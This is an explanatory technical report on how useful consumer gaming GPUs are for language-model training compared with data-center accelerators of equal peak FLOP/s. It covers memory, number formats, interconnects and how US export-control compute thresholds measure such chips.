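# How useful consumer GPUs are for AI training compared with data-center accelerators of equal peak FLOP/s

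## Consumer GPUs, data-center accelerators and what a training run asks of them

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed the first ones to draw video games, which need a separate calculation for each point on the screen. Neural networks need similar calculations, and GPUs have become the standard hardware for training them. NVIDIA, the largest maker, sells two broad lines. Consumer GPUs, such as the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, are graphics cards for gamers. Data-center accelerators, such as the A100, H100 and H200, are server chips for AI work and cost far more. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025), a paper on software for training language models on gaming cards, gives prices of $30,000 for an H100 and $2,000 for an RTX 4090.

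Consumer GPUs and data-center accelerators share a good deal of engineering. NVIDIA's architecture paper for the RTX 50 series places its gaming and data-center chips in one family, Blackwell, with similar support for low-precision arithmetic. The two differ mostly in how much memory a card has, how quickly it can read that memory, and how fast it can exchange data with other cards.

### The parts of a GPU that matter

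Most of the arithmetic in training happens in matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. An ordinary GPU core handles numbers one at a time. According to NVIDIA, a Tensor Core multiplies small matrices (grids of numbers) and adds up the results in a single instruction, and this operation makes up the vast majority of a neural network's computation.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does each second. Peak FLOP/s is the rate a chip would reach if its arithmetic units never waited for data, and it is calculated rather than measured. An RTX 5090 has 680 Tensor Cores, each doing 128 operations per clock cycle in 16-bit training arithmetic, at 2.407 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these gives 209.5 trillion operations per second, or 209.5 TFLOP/s, which is the figure NVIDIA publishes.

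The numbers reach the Tensor Cores from the card's memory. Memory capacity is how many gigabytes it holds, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between it and the arithmetic units. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of GDDR7 graphics memory. Its 512-bit interface carries 28 billion bits per second on each line, or 1,792 GB/s in total. Most data-center accelerators instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips next to the processor and costs more. The processor also has a small, very fast cache, 96 MB on the RTX 5090, but a model with billions of parameters is far too big to fit in it.

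A large run needs many cards, so the link between them matters too. Data-center accelerators have NVLink, a direct connection that NVIDIA built for this purpose. Consumer cards communicate over PCIe, the general-purpose interface that connects expansion cards to a computer. Servers communicate with each other over a network, which is usually slower than NVLink.

### One training step

A language model uses a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. It processes the text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Training repeats one step many times. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens with RTX 5090s. Each step used 1,536 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 6.3 million tokens in total, so the run needed roughly 220,000 steps.

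A step begins with the forward pass, in which tokens go through the model layer by layer. Each layer uses the Tensor Cores to multiply its input by matrices of weights. Between multiplications, the card runs lighter operations such as normalization, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. These lighter operations do little arithmetic per byte read, so memory bandwidth limits their speed. The forward pass also fills the memory, because the card has to keep many intermediate results (activations) for the next stage.

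The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the prediction error. Each weight matrix takes part in two multiplications, one to compute the gradient for its weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer, so the backward pass does about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. This arithmetic also runs on the Tensor Cores, while the card reads back the stored activations. A card seldom has enough memory to process its whole share of the tokens at once, so it usually works through them in micro-batches and adds up the gradients.

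In data parallelism, each card processes different examples and so ends the backward pass with a different gradient. The cards must combine these gradients over the link between them before updating any weights. At two bytes per number, a model with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of gradients. Pipeline parallelism gives each card different layers and sends activations only where one card's layers end and the next card's begin. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across cards, so the cards must exchange data within each layer, which is why Luo and colleagues avoided it on cards without NVLink.

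The step ends with the weight update. The common optimizer AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each change. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these averages take 8 bytes per parameter, which Schultheis and Alistarh calculate as 12 GB for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The update does only a few operations on each number it reads, so it depends on memory capacity and bandwidth and leaves the Tensor Cores nearly idle.

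### Six operations per parameter per token

To apply one weight to one token, a card multiplies and then adds, which is two operations. The forward pass thus costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the backward pass about 4. Hence the usual rule of thumb, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Schultheis and Alistarh counted the operations for a 7-billion-parameter model and got a total close to this rule's estimate. Per token, the weight matrices inside the layers take 39.2 billion operations, the final layer that scores candidate next tokens takes 3.3 billion, and attention, which compares the tokens of a passage with one another, takes 0.6 billion. These add up to 43.1 billion, or about 6.2 per parameter. The rule leaves out the comparisons in attention, which grow with the length of the passage, and any arithmetic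 that a program repeats to save memory.

By the rule, training Luo and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model takes about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Running at peak 16-bit throughput, one H100 would need about 4,700 hours and one RTX 5090 about 22,300. So about 4.7 RTX 5090s would match one H100 in speed if only arithmetic took time.

A rough calculation shows how the time spent exchanging gradients becomes significant as cards are added. Suppose RTX 4090s train the 7-billion-parameter model on 500,000 tokens per step, the batch size in Schultheis and Alistarh's speed tests. Four cards running at peak need 33 seconds for the arithmetic, while sending 14 GB of gradients over PCIe at 32 GB/s takes only 0.44 seconds. With 256 cards, the arithmetic takes about half a second, but each card still has to send close to 14 GB, so the exchange takes almost as long as the arithmetic. Forty-three H100s have the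 same combined peak as those 256 cards, and their exchange would take 0.03 seconds at NVLink speed.

Both exchange times are too low, because a group that size fills several servers and part of its traffic crosses a slower network. But exchanges can delay training by less than their full duration, because a program can send gradients for one layer while it computes the next. A larger batch also gives more arithmetic per exchange. Luo and colleagues' run used 6.3 million tokens per step, more than twelve times the batch in this example.

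### Number formats

A chip's peak FLOP/s depends on how many bits it uses for each number. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and less time to move, and the matrix units can process more of them per second. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, has a peak of 504 TFLOP/s in BF16, 1,008 in FP8 and 2,015 in FP4, according to NVIDIA's architecture paper for its professional cards.

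The drawback of using fewer bits is lower precision. BF16 uses eight of its bits for the exponent, which sets how large or small a number can be, so it covers a very wide range with few significant digits. FP8 has a version with four exponent bits (E4M3) and one with five (E5M2), which has a wider range but fewer significant digits. FP4 can represent at most 16 values. A program that trains in FP8 has to rescale numbers before converting them, or the largest ones would overflow. Schultheis and Alistarh use one scale for each matrix, while Luo and colleagues use one for each smaller group of values, down to groups of 128.

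FP8 training is mixed-precision training. Luo and colleagues ran 72 percent of the computation in FP8. This share consisted of the multiplications by the layers' weight matrices in the forward and backward passes, while attention and the stored weights stayed in longer formats. NVIDIA's paper on the RTX 50 series presents FP4 mainly as a way to run finished models in less memory, and neither of the two training systems uses it. BF16 is therefore the fairest format for comparing the hardware below, which includes chips too old to support FP8.

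### The hardware compared

| Hardware | Type | Dense BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link, both directions (GB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming card | 165.2 | 24 | 1.0 | 64, PCIe 4.0 | 450 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming card | 209.5 | 32 | 1.8 | 128, PCIe 5.0 | 575 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstation card | 503.8 | 96 | 1.8 | 128, PCIe 5.0 | 600 |
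| DGX Spark | Small desktop computer | about 125 (estimate) | 128, shared with the CPU | 0.27 | 50, network port | 240, whole machine |
| A100 | Data-center accelerator | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 600, NVLink | 400 |
| H100 | Data-center accelerator | 989.4 | 80 | 3.3 | 900, NVLink | 700 |
| H200 | Data-center accelerator | 989.5 | 141 | 4.8 | 900, NVLink | 700 |
| H20 | Data-center accelerator for China | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900, NVLink | 400 |

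"Dense" means the chip does every multiplication. NVIDIA often prints a second figure, twice as high, for matrices in which half the entries are zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training does not use such matrices, so the table omits that figure.

Some rows are better sourced than others. The arithmetic, memory and power figures for the three RTX cards come from NVIDIA's own specification tables. The A100 and H200 figures come from Luo and colleagues, who cite NVIDIA documents for them, and the H100 row comes from Schultheis and Alistarh. The H20 row is the least certain because it uses widely circulated figures rather than an NVIDIA datasheet.

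Even NVIDIA's own figures need some care. Its papers give the same BF16 rate for the RTX 4090 but different FP8 rates when the card keeps its running totals in 32 bits. The 2022 paper on the card lists 660.6 TFLOP/s, and the 2025 paper on its successor lists 330.3.

For the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's *Hardware Overview* gives a peak only for FP4 with the doubling for zeros, up to 1,000 TFLOP/s. The dense FP4 peak is therefore 500 TFLOP/s, and if BF16 runs at a quarter of the FP4 rate, as it does on the RTX PRO 6000, the dense BF16 peak is 125 TFLOP/s. Schultheis and Alistarh's measurement supports this estimate. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model on the machine in BF16 at 1,700 tokens per second and put this at 63 percent of its peak, which implies a peak near 116 TFLOP/s. The link figure comes from NVIDIA's statement that each network port carries up to 200 gigabits per second, or 25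 GB/s each way.

The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 use the same chip design, yet the workstation card's BF16 peak in the table is 2.4 times as high. A few more active cores and a higher clock speed account for a factor of 1.2. The remaining factor of two arises because the gaming card's Tensor Cores run at half speed when they keep running totals in 32 bits, as they do in these training systems. Luo and colleagues call this an artificial limit.

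The specifications also don't scale together, so the ratio of two chips' peak FLOP/s doesn't describe how they differ in memory or link speed. An H100 has six times the BF16 peak of an RTX 4090, but only 3.3 times its memory capacity and bandwidth, and 14 times its link speed. The H20 has lower peak FLOP/s than either gaming card but several times the link speed of both.

### Why rules make the comparison matter

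Governments and researchers who want to limit or monitor AI hardware need a way to measure it, and peak operations per second is convenient because it appears on the datasheet. Laws and proposals set thresholds above which they restrict a chip or cluster of chips, or require its owner to register it or accept monitoring. US export controls set their thresholds for single chips in total processing performance, which is peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the number format. For clusters, a common unit is the H100-equivalent, usually calculated by dividing the cluster's peak FLOP/s by that of one H100.

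In BF16 an RTX 5090 counts as 0.21 H100-equivalents. The 96 cards in the later phase of Luo and colleagues' run count as about 20 H100-equivalents, above one proposal's limit of 16 per cluster.

Gaming cards also move toward limits on peak arithmetic as they improve. Between NVIDIA's RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090, two generations later, peak BF16 throughput rose almost threefold, from 71.2 to 209.5 TFLOP/s. Memory bandwidth not quite doubled, and memory capacity went from 24 GB to 32 GB. A rule that counts only peak arithmetic doesn't account for the slower growth in memory bandwidth and capacity, so a gaming card can come close to a limit written for data-center chips.

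How much can a group of consumer GPUs contribute to a large training run compared with data-center accelerators of equal peak FLOP/s, and should thresholds account for the difference?

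## What equal peak FLOP/s means

The figure of 4.7 RTX 5090s per H100 is based on peak dense BF16 rates with 32-bit accumulation and the fastest version of a single H100. NVIDIA publishes several other peak rates for both products, and pairing them differently gives anywhere from 1.2 to 9.4 RTX 5090s per H100.

| Peak used for the H100 (TFLOP/s) | Peak used for the RTX 5090 (TFLOP/s) | RTX 5090s per H100 |
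|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense: 989 | BF16, dense, 32-bit totals: 209.5 | 4.7 |
| FP8, dense: 1,979 | FP8, dense, 32-bit totals: 419 | 4.7 |
| FP16, dense: 989 | FP16, dense, 16-bit totals: 419 | 2.4 |
| FP8, dense: 1,979 | FP4, dense: 1,676 | 1.2 |
| BF16, sparse: 1,979 | BF16, dense, 32-bit totals: 209.5 | 9.4 |
| BF16, dense, slower PCIe version: 757 | BF16, dense, 32-bit totals: 209.5 | 3.6 |

### Formats, sparsity and clock speed

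Going from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak rate on both chips, so the ratio stays at 4.7 as long as both use the same format. But the H100 doesn't support FP4, so a comparison of each chip's fastest format compares FP4 operations on the RTX 5090 with FP8 operations on the H100. Measured this way, the RTX 5090 has 85 percent of the H100's peak rate. This comparison is fair only if FP4 operations can replace FP8 operations in training, and neither of the training systems described above uses FP4. If FP4 training became routine, the RTX 5090 would gain a great deal on the H100, but not on data-center accelerators of its own generation, which also support FP4.

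Sparse rates cause simpler mistakes. In a datasheet for the H100, NVIDIA (2024) lists 2,000 TFLOP/s in FP16 and states only in a footnote that the rate is half as high without sparsity. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS", which is the card's sparse FP4 rate and 16 times its dense BF16 rate. Dividing the H100's sparse BF16 rate by the RTX 5090's dense one gives 9.4 RTX 5090s per H100, twice the correct number.

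Even a dense peak in a stated format assumes a clock speed. NVIDIA calculates its peaks at the boost clock, which is 2.41 GHz for the RTX 5090. At the card's base clock of 2.01 GHz, the BF16 peak would be 175 TFLOP/s. *Blackwell*, an article on the hardware review site Chips and Cheese, lists a maximum of 2.91 GHz that another reviewer observed, and at that speed the peak would be 253 TFLOP/s. A chip's peak in use can therefore be higher or lower than the published one.

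### The running total

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them in a large model. Adding these products to a running total is called accumulation, and the Tensor Core can keep that total with more bits than the numbers it multiplies have.

Those extra bits matter because rounding errors build up. FP16, a 16-bit format with more significant digits than BF16 but a narrower range, can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Once a running total in FP16 reaches 2,048, repeatedly adding 1 leaves it unchanged. A 32-bit total doesn't have this problem until it is thousands of times larger. NVIDIA describes its first Tensor Cores as multiplying in FP16 and accumulating in FP32 for training.

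NVIDIA halves the speed of tensor operations with 32-bit accumulation on older gaming cards as well as the RTX 5090. In FP16, the RTX 5090 reaches 419 TFLOP/s with 16-bit accumulation and 209.5 with 32-bit accumulation. The RTX 4090 drops from 330.3 to 165.2, and the RTX 3090 from 142.3 to 71.2. The same halving applies to FP8 on the two newer cards. For BF16, NVIDIA lists only the slower rate, so BF16 training has no faster option.

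FP4 is an exception because the RTX 5090's listed 1,676 TFLOP/s is already the rate with 32-bit totals. That is four times the card's FP8 training rate, instead of the usual two. The RTX PRO 6000's peak rate is therefore only 1.2 times the RTX 5090's in FP4, compared with 2.4 times in BF16, and its extra cores and higher clock speed explain about all of the FP4 difference.

This pattern supports Luo and colleagues' view that the limit is artificial. The limit may still be hard to remove. They modified NVIDIA's drivers to lift two restrictions on communication between cards, but their calculations still use the halved arithmetic rate.

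Luo and colleagues note that the FP8 Tensor Cores in Hopper data-center GPUs, including the H100 and H200, nominally accumulate in 32 bits but keep only 22 bits of effective precision. The FP8 ratio of 4.7 therefore compares two slightly different operations. The BF16 ratio avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer it.

### Total processing performance

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export controls on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the main control its present structure, and the text of the definition of total processing performance (TPP) appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

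TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually just the TFLOP/s figure on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the larger of the two numbers multiplied. Three further instructions settle most of the choices described above:

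- If a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts.
- If it has dense and sparse rates, the dense rate counts.
- The rate is the theoretical maximum, which the Bureau assumes to be the highest the manufacturer claims in its documents.

TPP is peak throughput multiplied by bit length, which makes different number formats comparable. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long has the same TPP in both formats. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,830 in BF16 (989.4 × 16) and 15,832 in FP8 (1,979 × 8).

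The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704, because the rule takes the highest value across number formats. FP4 gives 1,676 × 4 = 6,704, and FP16 and FP8 with 16-bit accumulation give the same result (419 × 16 and 838 × 8). BF16 with 32-bit accumulation, the slower rate used for training, gives 209.5 × 16 = 3,352. The definition does not adjust for accumulation precision, so this slower rate has no effect on a card's TPP.

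Excluding rates with 16-bit totals would hardly change the result. The RTX 5090 would still score 6,704 through FP4, which uses 32-bit totals. The RTX 4090 has no FP4, but it does 660.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, for a score of 660.6 × 8 = 5,285, the same as its best floating-point score. Integer operations count, since the Bureau's worked example includes 600 trillion of them at 8 bits.

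The Bureau of Industry and Security's later *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps the same definition and names the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. This is consistent with using the dense rate, since the H200's dense FP8 rate gives a TPP of 15,832, while its sparse rate would give about 31,700.

| Chip | BF16 rate with 32-bit totals × 16 | TPP | Share of an H100 by training rate | Share of an H100 by TPP |
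|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| RTX 4090 | 2,643 | 5,285 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 6,704 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 8,061 | 8,061 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 1 | 1 |

The RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 both have a higher TPP than the A100, although the A100 does 1.5 times as much BF16 training arithmetic per second as the 5090 and 1.9 times as much as the 4090. The gaming cards' TPP is higher because it is calculated from rates that ordinary training can't use.

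The difference also determines whether the main chip control exempts the two cards. It exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are both above 4,800, but would be far below it if TPP were based only on their training rates. The RTX 5080, the next model down, has a TPP of about 3,600 and is below the threshold either way.

The same factor of two applies to clusters. Luo and colleagues' 96 RTX 5090s count as 41 H100-equivalents by TPP but 20 by training rate. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow 37 of the cards by TPP and 75 by training rate. A proposal that uses H100-equivalents therefore has to specify how to calculate them.

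For current training methods, 0.21 is the better estimate of the arithmetic an RTX 5090 contributes. TPP is closer to a measure of what the chip's circuits can do in any use, including running finished models at low precision. That breadth may suit an export control, which has to cover many uses, but it makes TPP overstate what a gaming card contributes to training.

### An H100's worth of gaming cards

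Comparing chips at equal peak also requires deciding what counts as one chip, and the name "H100" covers several products. The SXM version, which mounts directly on a server board, has a dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, while a version that plugs into a PCIe slot has 757. In one edition of its datasheet, NVIDIA lists the H100 NVL as a pair of cards with 188 GB of memory and a sparse BF16 peak of 3,958 TFLOP/s. In another, it lists a single card with 94 GB and 1,671 TFLOP/s. Mistaking the pair for one chip would make it seem twice as fast as the SXM version. TPP avoids this confusion for single products because it applies to one integrated circuit at a time.

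The rest of this section compares one H100 SXM with a group of gaming cards that has the same combined peak. The table below gives the group's size by two measures, BF16 training rate and TPP.

| Hardware | Cards | BF16 training peak (TFLOP/s) | Total memory (GB) | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 1 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| RTX 5090s, equal training rate | 4.7 | 989 | 151 | 8.5 | 2,700 |
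| RTX 4090s, equal training rate | 6.0 | 989 | 144 | 6.0 | 2,700 |
| RTX 5090s, equal TPP | 2.4 | 495 | 76 | 4.2 | 1,360 |
| RTX 4090s, equal TPP | 3.0 | 495 | 72 | 3.0 | 1,350 |

A group of gaming cards that matches the H100's training rate has nearly twice its memory and draws almost four times as much power. If the cards are RTX 5090s, the group also has about two and a half times the H100's memory bandwidth. A group that matches the H100's TPP has close to the same total memory as the H100 but only half its training rate. Much of the larger groups' apparent memory surplus therefore comes from NVIDIA's halving of the cards' training rate, which doubles the number of cards needed to match the H100 in training.

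The totals are only partly comparable, because memory split across separate cards is less useful than the same amount on one chip. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the weights take 6 GB in 16-bit numbers, the gradients take another 6 GB, and AdamW's two running averages take 24 GB in 32-bit numbers. An H100 can hold all 36 GB with 44 GB left for activations, but a single RTX 5090 has only 32 GB.

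Five RTX 5090s can train the model if they divide the running averages among themselves. Each card then stores its own copy of the weights and gradients and a fifth of the averages, for a total of 16.8 GB. Together, the five cards use 84 GB to store what takes 36 GB on the H100. That leaves them 76 GB for activations, which is more than the H100 has left, but their advantage is smaller than it is in total memory.

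Memory bandwidth also adds up only when the cards divide the work. Each card processes its own share of the tokens, so all five can read different activations at once, at a combined rate of about 8.5 TB/s. But every card has to read its own full copy of the weights, and reading 6 GB takes 3.3 milliseconds on each RTX 5090, compared with 1.8 milliseconds on the H100. If a card needs data that only another card holds, it must fetch it over PCIe at no more than 64 GB/s, 28 times slower than reading its own memory.

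The mismatch grows with the size of the system. NVIDIA sells H100 servers with up to eight chips connected by NVLink. Matching the peak FLOP/s of an eight-chip server takes 38 RTX 5090s. Luo and colleagues put eight cards in each server, so 38 cards would fill almost five servers. Traffic that stays on NVLink inside the H100 server would have to cross PCIe and a network to get from one gaming-card server to another.

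Gaming cards cost less for the same peak FLOP/s. At Schultheis and Alistarh's prices, six RTX 4090s cost two-fifths as much as one H100, excluding the computers that house them. Luo and colleagues put an RTX 5090 at $0.31 per hour and an H200, which has the same BF16 peak as an H100, at $4.00. The equal-peak group of RTX 5090s would cost about $1.46 per hour, a little over a third of the H200's price. However, the $0.31 is Luo and colleagues' own estimate, which spreads the cost of their hardware and electricity over five years, while the $4.00 is a market rental price that probably includes the provider's profit.

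### The H20 and the RTX 4090

The RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the H20, a data-center accelerator NVIDIA made for China under US export limits, can be compared one to one because their training peaks are close, at about 165 and 148 TFLOP/s. If training speed depended only on peak FLOP/s, the RTX 4090 would train about 12 percent faster.

The H20 is better than the RTX 4090 in almost every other respect, with four times the memory, four times the memory bandwidth, 14 times the link speed and slightly lower power draw. In the time it takes to do a thousand BF16 operations at peak speed, the H20 can read 27 bytes from memory and the RTX 4090 can read 6. The H20 should therefore spend much less time waiting for data during the lighter operations between matrix multiplications.

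The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285, more than twice the H20's score of about 2,370. But the 4090 has a quarter of the H20's memory and a fourteenth of its link speed, so TPP is a poor guide to which chip would contribute more to a large training run.

A controlled training test of the H20 against the RTX 4090 is hard to find, but Schultheis and Alistarh's measurements on the RTX 4090 give a speed for the H20 to beat. One RTX 4090 trained their 7-billion-parameter model in BF16 at 2,700 tokens per second. At 43.1 billion operations per token, that is 116 TFLOP/s, or 79 percent of the H20's peak. Four RTX 4090s reached 10,900 tokens per second, again 79 percent of the combined peak of four H20s. One or four H20s would therefore have to sustain more than 79 percent of their peak to train this model faster than the same number of RTX 4090s.

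The result depends on software that works around the RTX 4090's small memory. The model's weights, gradients and optimizer averages take about 84 GB with 32-bit averages, which fits on one H20. Schultheis and Alistarh's program moves data between the card and the host computer's memory during training, and can store the averages in 16 bits. With a few cards, this slows training only slightly. The result doesn't show how the two chips would compare in a group of hundreds, where the cards exchange gradients more often relative to the arithmetic they do.

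Schultheis and Alistarh's closest measured comparison between a gaming card and a professional one uses the L40S, a server card with the same type of memory and PCIe link as the RTX 4090. Their speed and utilization figures for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models imply that the L40S has about 2.2 times the RTX 4090's BF16 peak. Across six model sizes, however, four L40S cards trained only 20 to 47 percent faster than four RTX 4090s in BF16, and 6 to 28 percent faster in FP8. The difference in peak FLOP/s therefore greatly overstated the difference in training speed in this test, even though the cards had the same type of memory and link. Schultheis and Alistarh think that power or heat limits kept the L40S from reaching its peak.

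## Memory: how much a card holds and how fast it can be read

A card that can run a finished language model often has far too little memory to train it. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 3 GB of weights in 16-bit numbers. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues calculated in *ZeRO* (2019), a Microsoft paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, that training it takes at least 24 GB.

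### Sixteen bytes per parameter

The 24 GB comes from counting what standard mixed-precision training with Adam stores for every parameter. AdamW, the version described earlier, stores the same quantities.

| Stored for each parameter | Bits | Bytes | Total for 70 billion parameters (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, as used in the forward and backward passes | 16 | 2 | 140 |
| Gradient | 16 | 2 | 140 |
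| High-precision copy of the weight | 32 | 4 | 280 |
| Running average of gradients | 32 | 4 | 280 |
| Running average of squared gradients | 32 | 4 | 280 |
| All | | 16 | 1,120 |

The second copy of each weight, stored in 32 bits, keeps small updates from being lost to rounding. One update may change a weight by less than 0.1 percent, but neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.4 to 0.8 percent apart, so a weight stored only in BF16 would round back to its old value. The 32-bit copy adds up many small updates until they are large enough to change the BF16 weight.

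A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs the full memory of 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090s before it processes any tokens. A group of RTX 5090s with the same peak FLOP/s as the H100s has more total memory, as described earlier, but that memory is split into 32 GB per card.

Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses, but some programs store less. The 84 GB given above for a 7-billion-parameter model counts 12 bytes per parameter, without the high-precision copy. With that copy, the model needs 112 GB and no longer fits on one 96 GB H20. Schultheis and Alistarh's program, LLMQ, can store every value in 16 bits, which takes 8 bytes per parameter. It converts the running averages by stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with odds set so that the average result equals the original value.

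Activations come on top of all this. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for one layer of a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models:

activation bytes per layer = *s* × *b* × *h* × (34 + 5 × *a* × *s* / *h*)

Here *s* is the number of tokens in a passage, *b* the number of passages in a micro-batch, *h* the hidden size (how many numbers represent each token) and *a* the number of attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel. A model with 80 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and 64 heads has roughly the shape of a 70-billion-parameter model. It produces 521 GB of activations for one passage of 4,096 tokens. The second term in the brackets accounts for 430 GB of that, because it grows with the square of the passage length. Current attention programs recalculate those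 numbers when needed instead of storing them, but the other 91 GB is still more than an H100 can hold.

### Four ways to need less

**Recomputation** saves memory by discarding most activations during the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass. Keeping only the input to each layer reduces the 91 GB in the example to 5.4 GB. Training normally takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the second forward pass adds 2, an increase of 33 percent. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on a family of models for robotics, gives the same figure. In training runs at NVIDIA, Korthikanti and colleagues measured a 30 to 40 percent increase in time.

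Most of that recomputation is avoidable if the card has some memory to spare. Some activations, such as those inside attention, take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recompute, so a program can discard those and keep the rest. Korthikanti and colleagues combined this with a way of dividing activations among cards that use tensor parallelism. They trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, and model FLOP utilization (MFU) rose from 42.1 to 54.2 percent. MFU is the arithmetic a training run needs per second divided by the peak FLOP/s of its chips. It excludes repeated arithmetic, so recomputation lowers it even when the chips are never idle.

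**Sharding.** In plain data parallelism, every card stores all 16 bytes for every parameter. Sharding gives each card only a part, and Rajbhandari and colleagues describe three stages of it. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 cards, each card stores 120 GB without sharding. Dividing the high-precision weights and running averages among the cards reduces this to 31.4 GB. Dividing the gradients as well reduces it to 16.6 GB, and dividing the 16-bit weights as well reduces it to 1.9 GB. The first two stages add no traffic in the simplest case, but dividing the gradients adds some when a card processes several micro-batches per step. The third stage raises traffic by 50% because each card has to fetch each layer's weights from the others just before using them.

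The 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, so the model fits on RTX 5090s only with the third stage, which splits the weights across cards too. Each of 96 cards would then store 11.7 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues used the same arithmetic in 2019 to calculate that 1,024 cards with 32 GB each could hold a trillion-parameter model. They didn't try to train one, because it could have taken more than a year on the hardware of the time.

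Sharding also makes small memories less of a handicap as the number of cards grows. Rajbhandari and colleagues trained a 60-billion-parameter model on 64 to 400 V100s, an older data-center accelerator, and found that doubling the number of cards more than doubled the speed, because each card had fewer numbers to store and could use the freed memory for larger batches. But Korthikanti and colleagues consider sharding less efficient than tensor and pipeline parallelism on large numbers of GPUs, and better suited to adapting existing models with limited resources.

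**Offloading.** A program can keep data in the computer's main memory, usually called host memory, which is larger and cheaper than the card's, and send it to the card when needed. The PCIe link that carries the data is much slower than the card's own memory. An RTX 4090 reads its own memory at about 1,000 GB/s but can receive at most 32 GB/s from the host. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite an earlier system that could spend half its training time on such transfers. More recent programs hide most of the delay by fetching the next layer while the card computes the current one.

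**Eight-bit formats.** Storing weights or activations in FP8 halves their size, but FP8 training saves less memory than that in practice. Luo and colleagues kept their stored weights and optimizer averages in longer formats, so they saved memory mainly on activations. Schultheis and Alistarh found that FP8 training took more memory than BF16 when they recomputed whole layers, because recomputation already discards the activations and converting to FP8 needs extra space.

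FP8 reduces accuracy rather than training speed. In tests at five model sizes, Luo and colleagues found that it raised prediction error slightly, by as much as cutting training compute by 2 percent would have. At 1.7 billion parameters, it made training 1.36 times as fast, which outweighed the loss of accuracy.

### LLMQ: training on gaming cards that are too small

LLMQ, which Schultheis and Alistarh released in December 2025, uses all four methods. The table gives the highest speed they found for each combination of card and model.

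| Hardware | Memory per card (GB) | Parameters | FP8 tokens/s | FP8 MFU | BF16 tokens/s | BF16 MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 | 0.5 billion | 16,500 | 70% | 13,000 | 85% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 | 7 billion | 1,400 | 70% | 900 | 79% |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 0.5 billion | 47,000 | 58% | 39,000 | 73% |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 7 billion | 4,300 | 61% | 2,700 | 71% |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 14 billion | 2,000 | 55% | 1,300 | 59% |
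| Four RTX 4090s | 24 | 32 billion | 3,400 | 51% | 2,200 | 65% |
| Four L40S | 48 | 32 billion | 4,200 | 29% | 3,000 | 40% |
| DGX Spark | 128, shared | 0.5 billion | 17,000 | 28% | 17,000 | 44% |
| DGX Spark | 128, shared | 7 billion | 2,400 | 47% | 1,700 | 63% |

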